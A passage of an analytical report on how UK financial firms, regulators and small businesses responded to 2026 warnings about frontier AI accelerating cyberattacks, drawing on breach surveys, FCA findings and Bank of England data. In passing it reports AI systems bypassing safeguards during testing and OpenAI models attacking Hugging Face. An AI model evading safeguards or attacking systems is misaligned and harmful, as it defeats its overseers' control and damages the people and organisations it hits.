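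All of the statements would have to be true, because a false claim about experts could leave real firms unprotected. A poll of security specialists could supply the statements if, for instance, most agreed that attackers are getting faster but disagreed about how soon defenders will catch up. The researchers would then quote different results to different firms. The agency and the association would also have to actually endorse the warning.

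The experiment should mainly measure what firms do. A link unique to each firm could show which ones signed up for the free Early Warning service, and the researchers could check six months later which had obtained a Cyber Essentials certificate. If the cost-loss model is right, disagreement among experts should reduce certificates more than sign-ups, because a certificate takes money and time. Another group of firms would get no warning at first, to show how many would have signed up anyway. This group should get the warning within a few weeks, so it could serve as a comparison for sign-ups but not for certificates.

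Asking firms what they believe could itself prompt them to act, so researchers should ask only a random subset about perceived consensus and belief. Their answers would help show where a warning failed.

The experiment would need about 3,800 firms per version, or roughly 15,000 for all four, to reliably detect a difference between 12% of firms signing up after one version and 10% after another. Finding out whether disagreement hurts the agency's warnings more than the association's would take about four times as many firms if that difference were also two points. Schiff and Schiff reached 7,300 offices by email, so a national agency that already writes to businesses could probably reach 15,000 firms. An agency could also start by sending only the second and fourth versions under its own name, which would take about 7,700 firms.

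## How organisations responded to official warnings in 2026

The responses to the 2026 warnings show how real organisations behaved, which most of the experiments don't. They can't show what effect expert disagreement had, because nobody randomly chose which firms received the warnings. The evidence is mainly about UK financial firms, and it is more about whether firms acted on the warnings than whether they believed them.

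### What British firms knew beforehand

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, describes British businesses shortly before the warnings. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, leaving out sole traders and firms with no IT or online presence.

Very few businesses thought of the government as a source of advice. When interviewers asked where they had looked for cyber security information, without offering a list, 27% named an outside IT or security consultant and only 1% named the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the counterpart of New Zealand's centre of the same name. When interviewers named Cyber Essentials, the certificate that the government recommends against AI-driven attacks, 17% recognised it, and 5% of businesses held it.

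Among 1,000 typical businesses, about 830 had not heard of the Cyber Essentials certificate, 120 had heard of it but didn't hold it, and 50 held it. Even if all 120 had held back because experts disagree about cyber risk, which is very unlikely, lack of awareness would still have stopped about seven times as many. A warning that depends on Cyber Essentials will therefore miss most businesses, whether or not they would have believed it.

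These figures probably make official advice look less effective than it is. In the survey, 24% of businesses had technical controls in all five areas that the certificate covers, which is more than had heard of the certificate. Some firms had evidently done what the government wants without knowing it, perhaps because a contractor set up their systems. Contractors may also pass on the NCSC's advice without saying where it came from. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, 44% had an outside cyber security provider. For a firm like the payroll bureau in Belfast, the contractor's belief in a warning may matter more than the owner's.

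Many firms' own experience also gave them little reason to spend money. In the year before the survey, 43% of businesses noticed a breach or attack, but half of those said the most disruptive one cost them nothing. Only about 5% of them put the cost at £4,000 or more, or roughly 2% of all businesses. Under the cost-loss rule, an owner who judged the danger by these figures could reasonably refuse an expensive precaution whatever the experts thought. However, surveys of this size miss most of the rare, very large losses, as DSIT and the Home Office acknowledge, and the frontier AI warnings were about a danger that past losses may not reflect.

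Before any of the 2026 warnings, all the large businesses in the survey already said that cyber security was a high priority for their senior managers, as did 89% of firms in finance or insurance. The share of large businesses with Cyber Essentials had also risen from 21% to 35% in a year. If it rises again in the next survey, the increase could be partly or wholly a continuation of that trend rather than a response to the warnings.

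The survey also included 44 longer interviews, in which people often mentioned news reports of attacks on big retailers. Those reports had drawn more attention to cyber risk inside organisations, but the share of businesses that trained their staff in cyber security stayed at 19%.

### The warnings from May to August

The first of the main financial warnings came on 15 May, when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement to the firms they regulate. (The FCA supervises how UK financial firms treat customers and markets.) They wrote that current frontier models could do more in cyber operations than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster, at greater scale and at lower cost.

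Most of the authorities' advice was specific. They said boards should understand the risk well enough to set a strategy, and budgets should allow for the extra danger from old systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should be able to sort and repair large numbers of flaws quickly, keep track of the outside software they depend on, including open-source code, and recover quickly from an attack. They also suggested checking insurance and considering automated defences that work at the speed of an AI-driven attack.

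According to the main text of the statement, firms "need to take action" in line with existing rules on operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its important services running). The statement ends with a note that it is not intended to introduce new expectations. A compliance officer who read both would probably conclude that nothing new was compulsory but that inaction could now be harder to excuse.

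| When | Sender | Who was to act | What the sender wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | UK financial firms | Better governance, faster repairs, control of suppliers, plans for recovery |
| 7 July | ESRB | Mostly other authorities in the EU | Supervision that takes account of frontier AI |
| 7 July | Bank of England | UK financial firms | Action on the May statement |
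| Plans due by 31 October | ECB | 110 banks | An action plan from each |
| Late August | Financial Stability Board | Financial institutions and technology providers | Preparation for simultaneous disruption |

On 7 July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) listed rapid advances in frontier AI among the main changes in risk since the previous December. MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026) reports that the Bank wanted firms to act on the May statement. The Bank had helped to write that statement, so this was a reminder, not independent evidence.

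UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, told its members that cyber risk was not new but that frontier AI could change its speed, scale and economics. It added that the Bank had confirmed it would consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk. Many members may read a trade body's summary instead of the original warning, and this one covered both the danger and the likely regulatory consequence.

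The ECB's letter was the most demanding of these messages, while the Financial Stability Board could only urge action. If both had the same effect on banks' behaviour, that would suggest formal power matters less than it seems to.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Much of the alarm in finance began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that experts thought the model's coding ability could offer new ways to find and exploit software flaws. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, suggested that the company might now be able to "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

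The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its own test results for Mythos Preview. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of AI companies' claims, called the alarm misplaced panic.

The government laboratory's tests measure what a model can do under conditions the testers choose, while Marcus's charge of panic is about how worried people ought to be, so the two do not necessarily contradict each other. A bank's security manager could accept every test result and still agree with Marcus if she thought that few criminals would get hold of such a model or that her bank repaired its flaws quickly enough. She could also reject his view of the panic as a whole and still think Bailey's phrase was too strong.

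The official warnings didn't depend on Mythos Preview alone. The joint statement of 15 May refers to current frontier models in general and mentions neither Mythos Preview nor any dispute among experts. Kim's experiment suggests that a reader who already knew that prominent critics disagreed might have trusted the statement more if it had explained which tests supported its claim about skilled practitioners.

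The authorities also disagreed about whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more. The ESRB expected attackers to benefit more in the short to medium term. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that the Bank of England, in the same week, thought it unclear which side would gain. Anyone trying to confirm the ESRB's warning could therefore find that a central bank, and not only sceptical academics, was less sure.

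This disagreement should have made little difference to what firms did, because a bank has to fix a flaw quickly whether attackers or defenders find it first. Even when defenders find it first, the bank has to install the software maker's update before criminals work out what it fixes. The Bank of England expected more frequent updates to be necessary, though it took no side on who would gain.

However, the Bank warned that updates can disrupt a firm's services. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank installs 100 major updates a year and that 1% of them cause an outage costing £500,000. Doubling the number of updates would add an average of one outage a year, at a cost of £500,000. A bank with fragile old systems could believe the warning completely and still hesitate, so a slow response isn't good evidence of disbelief.

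By autumn, the authorities could cite incidents as well as predictions. NDTV Profit's *AI Debt, Iran Conflict Can Deepen Financial Market Risks, BoE Warns* reports that Bailey pointed to recent cases of AI systems bypassing safeguards and called for rigorous testing of frontier models before and after release. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the whole subject as panic. They are weaker evidence about crime, because the best-known ones involved AI companies' own models during testing, not criminals attacking a chosen target.

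### What firms told the FCA

The FCA asked firms how they were using, testing and preparing for frontier AI, and published its findings on 2 September. The main finding was that AI is helping to uncover flaws faster than firms can deal with them. The FCA describes firms' organisational readiness as the primary challenge, ahead of any posed by the models.

After someone finds a flaw, someone has to check that it is real, decide how urgent it is, write or obtain a repair, test that the repair doesn't break anything, and install it. Frontier AI makes finding flaws much faster, but speeds up some of the later steps less. Firms told the FCA that experts discount a substantial proportion of the flaws the models report, and that the genuine ones can still put considerable pressure on the people who repair them.

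Suppose a bank's AI tools report 300 possible flaws a week, and its specialists dismiss 80% of them, leaving 60 real ones. If the engineers can repair 25 a week, the backlog grows by 35 a week and passes 1,800 within a year. Buying a better model would make the list longer, so the bank would do more good by hiring engineers or finding a quicker way to test repairs.

Several firms also reported changing how they decide which flaws to repair first. They paid more attention to how much disruption a complete attack would cause than to each flaw's severity score, because a frontier model can combine several low-severity flaws into one route through a company's defences. For example, one flaw might reveal staff usernames, another might allow unlimited password guesses, and a third might let an ordinary user gain an administrator's powers. None looks urgent alone, but together they could give an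 attacker control of the system.

These firms knew about frontier AI, thought it applied to them, and had begun to act. They lacked the capacity to do more, so persuading them that experts agree would have achieved little. The FCA's findings are the most direct evidence here that some organisations fail to act fully for reasons unrelated to the dispute among experts.

The FCA's findings don't show how common such organisations are, because it gives no counts and refers only to "firms", "some firms" or "several firms". The same wording could describe three enthusiastic banks and thirty reluctant ones. Disbelief may also be underrepresented, because companies that had tried frontier models could describe the results, while a company that had dismissed the warning as hype would have had much less to report.

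Few firms would tell their regulator that they thought the May statement was nonsense. An admission that repairs can't keep pace is more believable because it makes the firm look worse than silence would. But it could also help the firm, since a supervisor who accepts that everybody is overloaded may allow more time, as AFME had hoped the ECB would.

The FCA says that firms may need to distinguish observed risks and evidence about their own systems from more speculative scenarios. This advice suggests how firms might respond sensibly to expert disagreement. A bank that runs a model on its own software and finds a serious flaw can check the flaw itself, without deciding whether Marcus or Bailey was right about Mythos Preview. The public dispute probably matters most to organisations that can't run such tests. The FCA wrote its review particularly for small and medium-sized firms, many of which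 have no specialists to run them.

### The Bank of England's surveys before and after May

The Bank of England also asks financial firms twice a year what could threaten the UK financial system. Executives, usually from risk management or treasury departments, name five risks in their own words, and the Bank sorts the answers into categories. The Bank's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026) covers 57 firms that responded between 19 January and 16 February, before the launch of Mythos Preview.

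| Survey | Named cyberattack | Named AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, second half | 80% | 7% |
| 2024, first half | 70% | 14% |
| 2024, second half | 80% | 15% |
| 2025, first half | 73% | 16% |
| 2025, second half | 85% | 20% |
| 2026, first half | 82% | 32% |

In the next results, published on 30 September, a record number of participants named risks from AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*.

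AI would probably have set a record even without the warnings. The share had risen in every survey since 2023, and the largest rise in the table came before the May statement. In early 2026, 32% of 57 firms was 18 firms, so if the same number took part again, one more firm would have been enough for a record.

Firms may also have meant something other than cyberattacks when they named AI. In early 2026 the concerns the Bank singled out were AI companies' high share prices and the possibility of mass unemployment. AI shares then fell sharply in July, which could have led an executive to add AI to her list even if she had read nothing about software flaws. The Bank also puts each answer in only one category, so "cyberattacks using AI" has to count as either cyberattack or AI, and a change in people's wording could look like a change in their worries.

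Timing creates another difficulty. The second survey of 2025 ran from 28 July to 27 August, according to the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2025). If the equivalent 2026 survey followed a similar timetable, participants answered after the May statement and the July reports, but also after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. In that case, comparing the two averages cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the attack.

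The share of executives naming cyberattack would be closer to what the warnings were about, but at 82% it had little room to rise. Most of these executives already accepted that cyberattacks could harm the financial system. In early 2026, 77% also ranked cyberattack among the three risks their own firm would find hardest to manage, compared with 11% for AI. A warning might still have made them expect the harm sooner or take it more seriously, but the survey would detect either change only if it altered how they ranked their five risks.

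### What the survey of AI use adds

The Bank of England and the FCA published a third survey, on financial firms' use of AI, on 26 October. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of 196 firms used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

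Firms were using AI but had been careful about giving it power. Of the 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact decisions such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting future plans.

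This caution may be unrelated to the dispute about frontier AI. A bank could keep humans in charge of payments because agents make mistakes, customers complain, and someone at the firm is responsible if a payment goes to the wrong account. The previous survey was in 2024, so any change between the two surveys could also have happened long before May.

The results on suppliers are less reassuring. Outside companies provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of the most important ones. For the most important outside systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. The May statement had told firms to be able to identify, monitor and manage the outside software in their networks. A contract may give a bank compensation after a failure, but it doesn't help the bank's engineers find the flaws. Lewis Silkin also reports that three companies accounted for 79% of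 firms' relationships with cloud and computing providers, and that only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a provider.

Firms may still have taken the May statement seriously. A medium-sized bank has little chance of inspecting a large cloud company's systems, however worried it is. Government action could help more here than persuasion. The UK has a regime for regulating suppliers that are critical to finance. Insurance Journal reports that in April a parliamentary committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into that regime before the end of 2026. A month later, the Treasury told firms to manage the risks from their suppliers.

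### Why the response doesn't reveal what firms believed

A bank's spending alone cannot show whether its directors believed an official warning. If a bank doubled its spending on software repairs in the summer of 2026, its directors might have been convinced by the May statement, or they might have expected their supervisor to ask about it. They might also have been frightened by the Hugging Face attack or have planned the spending the year before.

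Pressure on UK firms also grew during the year. According to Legal 500, the head of the FCA, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October that its priority was to use its existing powers to the full, and the FCA confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to serious AI failures and near-misses. In November the regulators began consulting on their draft cyber guidance. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concluded that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank would include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of whether firms can keep services running through a severe incident.

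A firm that will have to take part in such a test has good reason to prepare for it, whatever its directors think of Mythos Preview. So the later a firm acted, the harder it is to treat its action as a sign of belief. This may not matter to regulators, since customers are better protected either way. But it makes it harder to tell whether expert disagreement weakens warnings, because firms under strong pressure could act on a warning even if they believed it much less.

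The content of the plans that the ECB wanted by 31 October would be better evidence of how seriously banks took the threat than whether the plans arrived on time. A board that took it seriously might replace an old payments system sooner, while one that only wanted to satisfy the ECB might list projects it had already approved. Supervisors who read all 110 plans could count how many included new spending, although some banks will have had little to add because they were already well prepared.

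Researchers could also compare how quickly different kinds of organisation install important updates. They can observe some of this from outside, since internet-connected computers often reveal which version of a program they are running. Insurers and hospitals, for example, may use the same software, but only the insurers answer to financial supervisors. If both became faster after May, persuasion or news of the incidents would be a plausible explanation, but if only the insurers did, supervisory pressure would be more likely. The comparison would be imperfect, because insurers may have more money to spend, and hospitals can't always restart a machine when an update is ready.

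Finding out whether expert disagreement affected these responses would require asking security chiefs whether they thought experts agreed about the risk and whether they believed the warnings, as well as what they did. The survey would have to be anonymous, because firms answering a regulator directly would mostly say what they thought it wanted to hear.

### A different signal in the United States

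President Trump's message in September 2026 was much less consistent. Axios reported in mid-September that he had rejected guardrails for AI. On 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies. The accord covers their internal controls and the use of outside auditors but is not legally enforceable.

The accord doesn't show that Trump had come to believe the warnings, since a politician might also sign it because the companies wanted it or because a voluntary promise could reduce demand for a law. It also doesn't show how the companies would behave, since a company can sign a promise that describes what it already does. The accord was for AI developers, whereas the financial warnings in Europe were for organisations that might be attacked. It didn't specify which flaws American banks and small businesses should repair, or by when.

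Mixed signals like these could affect how Americans respond to warnings from federal agencies. Confidence in the government's regulation of AI already depends partly on which party holds the presidency, so a president who dismisses guardrails might reassure many of his supporters and alarm many of his opponents. If a federal cyber agency issued a warning the next day, the two groups might already have reached opposite conclusions about the danger. It is not known whether people reacted this way.

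The contrast between the US and Britain is smaller for banks than for AI developers. Bailey also wanted authorities to understand and test the models before turning to regulation, although he expected that a formal framework might emerge over time. In both countries, supervisors could use existing powers to ask banks about their cyber defences, and they said their new documents set no new requirements. For a US bank, ignoring its examiner was riskier than ignoring what the president said about guardrails.

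### The missing evidence on the public

No published survey appears to have measured how the public responded to any of these warnings, including whether people had heard that the ESRB now rated cyber risk as severe, whether they believed it, or whether they had done anything to protect their own accounts. Pew and Annenberg had finished their interviews by March, and the Bank of England and FCA surveys cover financial firms.

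The next Breaches Survey could give a first indication of whether ordinary businesses responded to the warnings. If DSIT and the Home Office keep to their usual timetable, interviews will run until about December 2026 and the results will appear in spring 2027. The results would show whether more than 17% of businesses recognise Cyber Essentials and whether more than 5% hold it. The share holding it had already risen by two points in the previous year, so a similar rise would not be surprising even if no firm had heard a warning.

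A poll of the public would cost little compared with most of the measures the authorities want banks to take. It would need to include at least one invented warning among the real ones, because some people tell interviewers they have heard of almost anything. If 20% said they recognised a real warning and 15% said they recognised an invented one, the real warning would have reached few people.
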